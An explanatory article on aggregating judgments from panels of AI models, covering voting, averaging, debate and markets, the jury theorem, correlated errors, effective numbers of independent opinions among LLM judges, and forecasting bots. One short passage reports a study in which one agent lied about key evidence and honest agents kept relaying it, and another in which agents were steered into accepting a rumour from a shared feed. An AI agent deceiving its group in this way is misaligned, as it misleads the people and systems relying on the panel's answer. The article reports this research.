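# Belief aggregation and influence aggregation when combining judgments from many AI models

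## What is the difference between adding up beliefs and adding up influence?

Developers and researchers often put one question to several AI models, or to the same model many times, and combine the answers into one. They hope to benefit from the old idea that people in a crowd who think separately make different mistakes, which cancel out. A panel is the set of models, or of repeated samples from one model. A judgment is the answer, probability or rating that one model gives to one question.

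There are four common ways to combine a panel's judgments. The simplest is a vote. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes the standard approach in competition mathematics, which is to run one model on a problem many times and submit the most frequent answer. Averaging works for numbers and probabilities. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, averaged up to 30 model estimates of quantities in physics, geography and demographics. In a multi-agent debate, models answer, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again for one or more rounds, for example to correct one another's arithmetic. In a market, participants trade contracts that pay one unit of money if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A company could give ten models a budget each and read the price of "the shipment arrives by Friday" as a probability.

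Belief aggregation weights each judgment by the evidence behind it, meaning how accurate the judgment is and how independent it is of the others. Influence aggregation weights judgments by something else, such as the number of copies of a model, repetition, stubbornness, status or budget. A vote, an average, a debate or a market can do either, so the name of the procedure is a poor guide to which one is happening. The difference depends on what determines each participant's influence weight, which is the share of the final result due to its starting judgment.

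*Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) uses a coin example to show what following the evidence requires. Ahmed has watched 100 tosses, of which 30 were heads. Beatrice has watched 10, of which 3 were heads. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.3, so their average is also 0.3, but that average leaves out how much evidence the group has. If the two watched different tosses, the group has seen 33 heads in 110. If Beatrice's ten tosses were among Ahmed's hundred, the group has seen only 30 in 100, because Beatrice adds no new evidence. The amount of evidence affects how far an estimate should move when new tosses arrive. After ten more heads in a row, an estimate based on 3 heads in 10 should rise to about 0.65, but one based on 33 in 110 should rise only to about 0.36. The paper's rule is "do not leave anything out, do not overcount." AI models rarely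 come with the equivalent of a toss count, so in practice people use track records and error correlation instead, the latter being the degree to which models are wrong on the same questions.

The literature has no fixed definition of these two terms. Statisticians and philosophers often use "belief aggregation" for any method of merging several probabilities into one, good or bad. Several fields discuss the contrast between the two, mostly under other names. In work on voting and expert opinion, *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) surveys models in which every group member has the same impact and models in which impact depends on expertise. Researchers who study social learning use the terms "wisdom" and "herding". *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes a group's estimate as a weighted sum of its members' starting signals.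 The group is wise when the weights spread out, and it herds when a few members hold most of the weight however large the group grows. In finance, the concern is the influence of wealth. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) models a market in which the price of "yes" is the money staked on yes divided by all the money staked. The model gives every trader the same endowment, so it excludes the differences in wealth found in real markets.

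### Holding the evidence fixed

A working test for telling belief aggregation from influence aggregation is to hold the evidence fixed and change only the number of copies of a model, how often a judgment is repeated, how strongly a model resists changing its answer, or its budget. If the result changes, the part that changed came from influence.

All four procedures fail even in a simple case. Model A puts the probability of "yes" at 0.8, while models B and C each put it at 0.2. The changes in the table add no new facts.

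| Procedure | Result with equal standing | Change that adds no evidence | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | no, 2 to 1 | count A's answer seven times | yes, 7 to 2 |
| Average | 0.40 | enter A's 0.8 seven times | 0.67 |
| Debate | 0.40 | A never revises | 0.80 |
| Market | 0.33 | give A seven units of money, B and C one each | 0.78 |

The debate row uses the DeGroot model, a standard model of social learning in which each participant repeatedly replaces its belief with a weighted average of the group's beliefs. With equal weights, all three models converge on 0.40. If A never changes its belief, B and C move toward it until they reach 0.80. In the market row, every trader stakes its whole budget on the side that looks underpriced. Real models and traders behave less mechanically, so the table shows what can happen but not how large the effect is in practice.

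Among models that talk to one another, repetition is probably the hardest of these changes to spot. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) describes groups of agents that had to pool scattered facts while one agent with key evidence lied. Honest agents could keep relaying the false evidence after the liar had left. Anyone counting messages would then count the same lie many times, so the paper recommends keeping first-hand evidence separate from relayed claims.

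*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating influence by testing it without any evidence. Each population had 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each agent's memory had 20 slots, all initially filled with a meaningless five-letter label that was different for each model. Agents were then repeatedly paired at random, and one output a label while the other stored it. In all seven model families, the population most often settled on the strongest model's label. With only two models from the Claude 5 family, twelve agents each, the larger model's label won 81% of the runs, where chance is 50%. No label was correct, so the effect came entirely from influence. The same influence might well help on a factual question, since stronger models are more often right, but it doesn't depend on their being right.

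### Seven samples of one model

Suppose someone samples model A seven times on a yes-or-no question and gets yes each time, then samples models B and C once each and gets no from both. Yes wins 7 to 2 if we count samples, but no wins 2 to 1 if we count models. We can't tell which count is right, if either, without knowing how independent the samples and the models are.

The probability of yes depends heavily on whether A's seven yes answers are independent. Suppose every answer is right 70% of the time, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. Each independent answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If all nine answers are independent, yes leads by five votes, so the odds are about 69 to 1 and the probability of yes is close to 99%. If A's seven answers amount to a single opinion, no leads by one vote and the probability of yes is 30%.

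On most questions, repeated samples from one model are much closer to a single opinion than to several separate ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that if the samples are independent draws for a given question, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong, as the number of samples grows. Extra samples therefore help show what A usually answers, but not whether that answer is correct. If A would answer yes only 60% of the time, one sample can easily misrepresent it, and seven are less likely to. Often, one sample is enough to show the usual answer. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models voted on behalf of simulated voters, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of them. Reasoning modes don't stop a model from repeating its errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched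 reasoning on and off in the same models and found that two wrong answers from one model were more likely to match with reasoning on, in all ten comparisons.

Counting by models is not automatically better, because it assumes that the three models are equally accurate and make errors independently. B and C may share a base model or have read the same mistaken web page, in which case their two answers should count as roughly one and the panel is tied. A may also be a much better model than the other two.

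### When counting votes works

Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1785 when a head count deserves trust. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability $p$, that $p$ is greater than one half, and that one voter's being right has no bearing on whether another is. Under those assumptions the majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are (in odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the formula for $N$ voters, where $m = (N+1)/2$ is the smallest majority:

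$$P_N = \sum_{h=m}^{N} \binom{N}{h} p^h (1-p)^{N-h}$$

If five voters each have an accuracy of 0.7, exactly three are right with probability 0.309, four with 0.360 and all five with 0.168, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With eleven voters it is right about 92% of the time. Less accurate voters need a much larger group to pass 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* gives the required size as 17 for voters with an accuracy of 0.6 and 71 for voters at 0.55. If accuracy is below one half, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

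Independence is the most important assumption, and a little copying is enough to break it. Grofman and colleagues include a theorem of Owen's about an opinion leader. Suppose everyone in a very large group is right 60% of the time on their own, and each member copies one leader with probability 0.2. When the leader is right, about 68% of the group votes correctly: the 20% who copy, plus 60% of the other 80%. When the leader is wrong, only 48% does. The majority therefore always votes with the leader, and the group is right 60% of the time, as often as one person. An ordinary vote has aggregated influence, even though every member's private evidence is as good as before.

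A secret ballot would stop voters from copying each other, but it would not make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and methods, and these common causes tend to make them right or wrong on the same questions. Language models trained on much the same text are in a similar position.

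### Why good panels still disagree

It is tempting to read a split vote as a sign that something has gone wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that even an ideal panel, with competent and fully independent members, will often look divided. They define visible dissent as at least two votes on each side. For $K$ advisers with accuracy $p$ and error rate $q = 1-p$, its probability is

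$$P_{\text{vis}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp+q) - p^{K-1}(Kq+p)$$

The two subtracted terms cover the unanimous and near-unanimous outcomes, in which at most one adviser is right or at most one is wrong. At an accuracy of 0.7, the formula gives visible dissent about 44% of the time with five advisers and 89% with eleven, so "usually divided" is true of larger panels but not quite of small ones. When advisers are more accurate, visible dissent still becomes common, but only in larger panels. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet there is visible dissent in 61% of cases. If the advisers' accuracy is below 0.8, visible dissent becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. At 0.7, this happens from 14 advisers on.

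A split vote therefore doesn't prove failure, but a narrow one justifies less confidence in the majority. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

Too little disagreement can be more worrying than too much. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong, and that shared errors make the all-wrong case more common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models label pairs of sentences and compared the results with the majority label of 100 human annotators. Independent voters as accurate as these models should be wrong in about one in ten thousand unanimous decisions. The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on about 9% of them. Kohli estimates that their effective number of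 opinions was about two, meaning that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

### A faithful sum can still be wrong

A panel can weight and add up its members' beliefs correctly and still reach a wrong answer if those beliefs share an error.

A more realistic version of the jury theorem, described in Dietrich and Spiekermann's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, assumes that the evidence voters share is helpful on most questions and misleading on some. Adding voters still makes the majority more accurate, but only up to the probability that the evidence points to the right answer, plus half the probability that it favors neither answer. If every juror believes a witness who lies in 15% of trials, a million jurors will get about 15% of the verdicts wrong.

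Fortuna and Bertalanič found something similar in their estimation tasks, where about 87% of the squared error came from biases that all samples of a model shared on a given item. Averaging can cancel only the scatter around the bias, so it cut the error by about 6%. Going from one sample to thirty raised the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth from 31.6% to 33.4%. No sample had too much weight, and the average fairly summarized the model's estimates, but those estimates were biased.

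Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared reading material can also lead models to the same mistake. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that drew on one common feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and under review by a judge model, even though the judge could see the original material.

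The fixed-evidence test will not detect a mistake that the models share. A method that counts each model once and ignores every copy passes the test but still returns the shared mistake. Detecting it requires an external check that doesn't rely on the panel's opinion, such as running the code or waiting for the outcome.

### Influence that accuracy has earned

Unequal influence carries information when a participant earned it by being right. Grofman and colleagues give the best possible rule for independent voters of differing accuracy, which is to weight each vote by $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the voter is right. Their example is a group of five with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one of the two best members gives 90% accuracy, while a plain majority gives just under 88%. If the two best members get a full vote each and the other three share a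 single vote, accuracy rises to about 93%. The weaker members still help, mainly by breaking ties when the two best disagree.

The rule also settles the seven-samples example, if someone has measured how accurate the models are. A's seven answers count as one opinion, so the number of samples doesn't affect the result. If B and C are independent of each other and each right 70% of the time, A's yes outweighs their two noes only when A is right more than about 84.5% of the time. At 80%, for example, no is still the better answer.

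When a model's weight comes from its track record, the fixed-evidence test must therefore hold that record fixed too, because it is part of the evidence. Raising A's weight because A has done well on similar questions is belief aggregation, but raising it because A is more assertive, newer or more expensive is not, unless those traits are associated with accuracy on the question at hand.

In open discussion nobody sets the weights, and a model's influence tends to depend on its own confidence instead of its track record. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) finds that groups gain from unequal influence when their members are diverse and well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Badly calibrated confidence gives influence to the wrong agent. Markets might do better here, because a trader who keeps being wrong loses money and therefore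 influence over the price. Airiau and colleagues prove that, under specific assumptions, the option with the higher market price is the one a weighted majority vote would choose, so in principle a market could weight traders by accuracy without anyone measuring it. This works only to the extent that traders' money reflects past success, which a budget handed out at the start does not.

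## How many independent opinions does a panel of models contain?

Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that the errors differ. Suppose a panel gives $N$ estimates of the same quantity. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how widely the errors scatter, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average is a sum over all $N^2$ ordered pairs of members, divided by $N^2$. In $N$ of those pairs a member is paired with itself, and the term is $\sigma^2$. In the other $N(N-1)$ pairs the term is $\rho\sigma^2$. This gives

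$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

An average of $n$ independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of opinions:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, used the same correction in 1965 for surveys whose respondents come in clusters, such as neighbors. With no correlation the formula returns $N$, and with perfect correlation it returns 1. In between, the effective number rises with $N$ toward a ceiling of $1/\rho$. Ten models with an error correlation of 0.7 count as 1.37 opinions, and a thousand count as 1.43. At a correlation of 0.4 the ceiling is 2.5, and at 0.1 it is 10. After the first few models, lowering the correlation raises the effective number far more than adding models does.

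When answers are either right or wrong, researchers score each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0 and apply the same formula. If two models are each wrong on 30 of 100 questions, both would be wrong on about 9 questions if their errors were uncorrelated, and on about 17 if the correlation were 0.4.

### What the number leaves out

Two panels that count as the same number of opinions can differ widely in how often their majority is right, because the formula only describes how much an average scatters. Suppose two very large panels have members who are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4, so that both panels count as 2.5 opinions. In the first panel, all members give the same answer on 40% of the questions, and that answer is right 70% of the time. They answer the rest independently, and the majority is right on 88% of all questions. In the second panel, every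 member is right on 48% of the questions, and on the other 52% the members answer independently and are each right only 42% of the time. The majority is then right on just 48% of all questions, far below the 70% that a single member achieves.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula also assumes all members' errors have the same variance. For right-or-wrong answers, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a model's accuracy. A panel that mixes models with accuracies of 58% and 90% breaks this assumption, so its effective number is only approximate.

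Repeated samples from one model are a special case. The samples never influence one another, so it may seem odd that their errors correlate at all. Fortuna and Bertalanič show where the correlation comes from. If the model is right on question $k$ with probability $p_k$, and $\bar p$ is its average accuracy, then

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

If a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question, its samples have a correlation of zero, and voting over them works as Condorcet described. If it instead always gets the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong, the correlation is 1 and further samples add nothing. The 13 models in the study were much closer to the second case, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.93, so 30 samples counted as between 1.07 and 1.53 independent opinions. When one model was tested at higher temperatures, which make output more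 random, its extra answers spread over wrong options and the vote's accuracy stayed the same.

### Different models, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards. One, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other, Stanford's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

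Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Overall agreement would be a misleading measure of independence, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. On HELM, each question has three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, random errors would match 13% of the time, but the models' errors matched 42% of the time. Two HELM models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

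A regression then related each pair's agreement to the models' traits. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture about 8. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2 points, while accuracy mattered much more. Two HELM models of average accuracy from different developers would match on about 60% of their joint errors, and on about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Picking the best model from each company, a natural way to assemble a panel, may therefore select for shared errors.

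These correlations cause practical problems. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker tended to accept wrong answers that it would also have given, which made weaker models look better than they were. They also had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions, and simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but when each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

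Overlapping training text and shared architectures probably cause much of the overlap in errors. Preference training, which rewards models for answers that raters like, may add to it. The regression identifies traits associated with shared errors, but it can't measure how much each trait contributes to them.

### Panels of judges

Researchers who use models as judges have begun to report the effective number of independent opinions in their own panels. In Kohli's panel of nine, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. About half of the errors on those 51 items were the same mistake, calling two sentences contradictory when they weren't.

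*SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labeling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Judges from the same model family had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so a new prompt added less independence than a new family did. Family mattered less in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where ten open-weight judges compared pairs of answers. Neither model family nor prompt style nor training seed explained most of their shared errors, although one dataset showed a family effect.

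| Panel | Judgments | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten models | 10 | 0.21 (implied) | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, their best five-model mix | 5 | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, five small models | 5 | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, samples of one model | 30 | 0.64 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

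A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than every one of its judges, even though its 21 votes counted as only 2.6 independent ones. But treating the votes as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs of answers, a statistical test that treats the 1,000 votes as separate observations will give far too narrow a margin of error. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends treating each pair as one observation.

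### Voting where nothing checks the answer

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voting makes models more truthful on questions that no program can check. Five open models from three families, ranging from 4 to 235 billion parameters, each answered every question 25 times at each of two temperature settings. The questions all had two possible answers and came from BoolQ (factual questions), Com2Sense (whether a scenario makes sense), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and a new set of forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended.

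The study compared five ways of turning the samples into one answer:

- take the majority;
- take the answer given with the highest stated confidence;
- weight votes by stated confidence;
- weight votes by how popular the model predicted its answer would be;
- take the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

The last rule can select the correct answer even when only a minority gives it. Suppose 80% of people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 20% know that it is Harrisburg. The first group expects 95% of people to say Philadelphia. The second group knows that the mistake is common and expects 80%. The average prediction is 92%, but only 80% say Philadelphia, so Harrisburg is more popular than predicted and the rule selects it. This depends on the minority knowing both the correct answer and that most people get it wrong.

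None of the rules consistently beat a single sample. The table gives the results for majority voting at the higher temperature, with each model voting on its own.

| Questions | Accuracy of one sample | Change when 25 samples vote |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61% to 80% | −0.1 to +5.9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% to 28% | −3.1 to +1.6 points |
| Forecasts | 49% to 53% | −3.9 to +1.2 points |
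| Com2Sense | 52% to 76% | −23.8 to +1.5 points |

Pooling all five models, for 125 votes per question, didn't produce a consistent winner either. The models' stated confidence helped little, because it tracked other samples' answers about as well as it tracked the truth. The models were much better at predicting how a vote would go than at predicting whether their own answers were correct.

The general result fits the measured correlations, but some of the details deserve less weight. Each set had 100 questions, except Humanity's Last Exam, which had 35, so the margins of error are around ten points or more and a real gain of three or four points could go unnoticed. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam were chosen because leading models had failed them, so it is a poor test of whether the majority tends to be right. Reversing the surprisingly popular rule scored 80% there, but that is less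 striking because the models get most of the questions wrong anyway.

The large drops on Com2Sense, where one model fell from 62.5% to 38.9%, are also hard to explain by voting alone. For voting alone to cause this, the model would have to be right on roughly 40% to 50% of its samples for most of the questions it lost. Such narrow majorities should often flip in new samples, yet the most common answer on Com2Sense changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. The study's handling of unclear answers may account for part of the drop.

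Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested models on questions with no right answer. They showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Shared knowledge can't explain this agreement, and neither can a shared preference for one letter, because kappa adjusts for how often each model picks each letter. The models must have reacted to particular strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them. Similar habits could also align models' guesses on real questions that none of them can answer, though the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens.

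The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, under the title *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. Its lay summary suggests a more modest use for agreement among models, as a sign that a question needs extra checking.

### Beating the best member, or the average one

On the Colombian law benchmark, the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%. The models' individual accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged about 75%, so the vote was almost ten points better than the average and beat 11 of the 15 models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that majority voting does not help. That is right for someone who already knew which model was best and could use it alone, but the vote would have been a good choice for anyone who didn't.

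The vote also fell short of the best model because every model had one vote, so the two that scored below 60% counted as much as the two best. Weighting votes by accuracy might have closed part of the gap even with the same shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same pattern. Their best mix of five models scored 83.2%, which was 22 points above its average member and about 4 points below its strongest.

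At least one model was right on 98.4% of the benchmark's questions, but this is weak evidence of what the panel collectively knew. With four options per question, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

Yuxiang Wei and colleagues (December 2026) had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the panel's ratings agreed with those of independent human reviewers about as well as the ratings of 2.4 to 3 humans would. Together, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. Wei and colleagues also had nine models decide on submissions after reading the reviews. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8%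 when they read human ones.

The figure of 2.4 to 3 is measured in human reviewers, a different unit from the effective numbers in the table above, so it depends on how good each model is as well as on how much the models overlap. It also uses human opinion as the standard, so the main measure of missed weaknesses gave a model no credit for noticing a real flaw that no human had mentioned.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, avoided that problem by planting 100 known errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Pooling worked well partly because an error counted as found if any one system reported it, so the majority could not outvote a model with unusual strengths. However, this rule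 also pools every system's false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

### Shared mistakes or hard questions?

Models' errors can be highly correlated because some questions are harder than others, even if the models share no defect. Suppose any model gets the easy half of the questions right 90% of the time and the hard half right 50% of the time. Two models with nothing in common except these success rates will have an error correlation of 0.19, because both make most of their mistakes on the hard half. Panels of people would show the same effect.

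Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, offers a way to remove it. The two-parameter version gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$, and each question $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which says how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ right on question } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

The formula, fitted to the answers, predicts how often each model should fail on each question. Difficulty doesn't explain any correlation between the models' failures that remains after subtracting those predictions.

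Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, applied this adjustment to existing results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median pair had a chance-adjusted agreement score of 0.498 before the adjustment and a residual correlation near zero (−0.018) after it. Only about 4% of the possible pairs had enough questions in common to compare. When ten models answered the same 1,500 new questions in a separate test, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained. Models that failed together were mostly from different developers. As a rough illustration, ten models count as 1.8 opinions if 0.498 is used as the error correlation in the formula, and as 6.2 if 0.068 is used.

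The raw correlation is the right figure for an ordinary vote, because a person reading a 10 to 0 result usually doesn't know whether the question was hard, and the raw figure reflects that uncertainty. The adjusted figure measures whether the models share some hidden flaw beyond finding the same things hard.

Even for that purpose the adjustment can remove too much, because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' answers. If every model has learned the same false claim, the question will look hard, and the formula will attribute their shared error to the question's difficulty. An average is also a poor guide to special cases. In Zinner's experiments, a severe conflict in the models' instructions made joint failures about four times as common.

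The specific wrong answers that models choose are more informative. If a question were merely hard, wrong answers should be spread over the options, but Kim and colleagues found that they matched far more often than chance would predict. The Colombian benchmark's 87% also supports this. But matching errors don't prove that the models share a weakness that people lack, because a question can contain a wrong option that would fool people too. Giving the same questions to people and comparing their wrong answers with the models' would help to separate these two explanations.

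Faulty questions and answer keys also inflate the correlation. Some of the hardest Colombian questions referred to a document that the models did not have or to a court ruling from after their training. One question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the effect of bad keys on their estimation questions, where the models' typical errors had an average correlation of 0.63 across pairs of models. They removed 144 of the 529 questions because the reference answer looked implausible, meaning that it differed from the models' median answer by more than a factor of 1,000. The correlation fell to 0.41. That rule would also remove any question on which the key was right and most of the models were badly wrong, so the true figure may lie in between.

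### Where wrong answers scatter

A plurality vote selects the right answer if it is the most common one, even when the model is right less than half the time. If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and its errors are spread evenly over six other answers, each wrong answer appears only 10% of the time, and a vote over enough samples will pick the right one. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is right 40% of the time gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, so the vote would pick the wrong answer.

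Mathematics often resembles the first case, because there are many ways to get a calculation wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at problems on which the most common answer was wrong. On AIME, a competition for strong high school students, that answer made up 20% to 63% of all wrong answers, depending on the model. On MATH, an easier set of problems, it made up 65% to 87%. They credit the success of repeated sampling in mathematics to tools that check answers, but plain voting can work there too. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, the two models that reasoned before answering gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from a vote of 30 samples. The other models, which had to answer first and explain afterward, gained at most one point.

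This also limits what the yes-or-no experiments can show. In one important respect, two-option questions are the least favorable setting for voting, because all the wrong votes must land on the same answer, though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favorable.

Numerical estimates can fall on both sides of the truth. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models from different companies to estimate the weights of people and objects and the prices of products from photographs. The median of the three estimates was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. In one example, two models guessed too low and the third too high, and the median was nearer to the true weight than the other two guesses. Sampling one model at higher temperatures brought no significant benefit. Fortuna and Bertalanič's five small models together also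 did better than their best member on estimation, but worse than it on multiple-choice and mathematics questions.

### Why teams of forecasting bots do better

Results on forecasting seem to conflict. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that every voting rule performed at chance level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus with ten professional forecasters, on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

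The most likely reason is a difference in available information. The models in the chance-level study were given only a question about events after their training ended, could not search for news, and had to answer yes or no. A Metaculus bot can look up recent reports, run a model several times and produce a probability.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) helps to separate the effects of information and model quality. Douven asked 15 models, including versions of Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini Pro, for probabilities without letting them search. The questions came from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On the 94 questions settled after every model's training had ended, the average forecast was on the right side of 50% only 51% of the time. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.313, worse than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%.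 Stronger models alone were therefore not enough to produce good forecasts. Across all the questions, the ten models from large providers did much better than five small ones, but most of that lead disappeared on these 94, probably because the newer models had seen some of the earlier outcomes in training.

Douven fitted a weighted combination of the models on 160 earlier questions, and it scored better overall than the plain average on the new ones, with a Brier score of 0.241. Models whose errors were more independent got larger weights, but the weights had almost no relation to the models' accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from those models lowered the combined forecast. The improvement should be treated with caution, because the weighted forecast beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions and its overall lead came from large gains on some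 of them.

Other comparisons with people also suggest that models can forecast well under better conditions. Douven describes an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

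Selection also matters. The Metaculus team was made up of the ten best bots from a much larger field, while the chance-level study pooled five models regardless of their forecasting record. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the fall 2025 tournament and found that the software built around the models makes a much larger difference once everyone uses leading models. Bots built on the same few models could still make many of the same errors. The team's tie with the professionals doesn't rule this out, because ten accurate bots can match the professionals even if their forecasts are nearly identical. Comparing the team with its best single bot would show how much combining the forecasts added.

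## Does discussion between models move them toward the truth?

Among people, discussion sometimes corrects mistakes and sometimes spreads them. The information cascade is a simple model of how mistakes spread. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* by Banerjee both described it in 1992. In the model, people choose between two options one after another. Each person has a private clue and sees the earlier choices, but not the clues behind them.

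Suppose option A is right, each clue points to the right option 70% of the time, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue. An unlucky start might go like this:

1. The first person's clue points to B, so they choose B.
2. The second person's clue also points to B, so they choose B too.
3. The third person's clue points to A. But the first two choices reveal two clues for B, so B still has a 70% probability, and the third person chooses B.
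4. The fourth person realizes that the third would have chosen B whatever their clue was, so the third choice adds no information. The fourth person also faces two clues for B and chooses it, and so does everyone after them.

A thousand people can end up choosing B because of two clues. With these numbers, the queue settles on the wrong option 15.5% of the time, however long it gets, which makes it about as accurate as a secret vote of five people. Everyone reasons correctly from what they can see, but their choices stop revealing their own clues. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that cascades are fragile, because a little new public evidence can outweigh the few clues they rest on.

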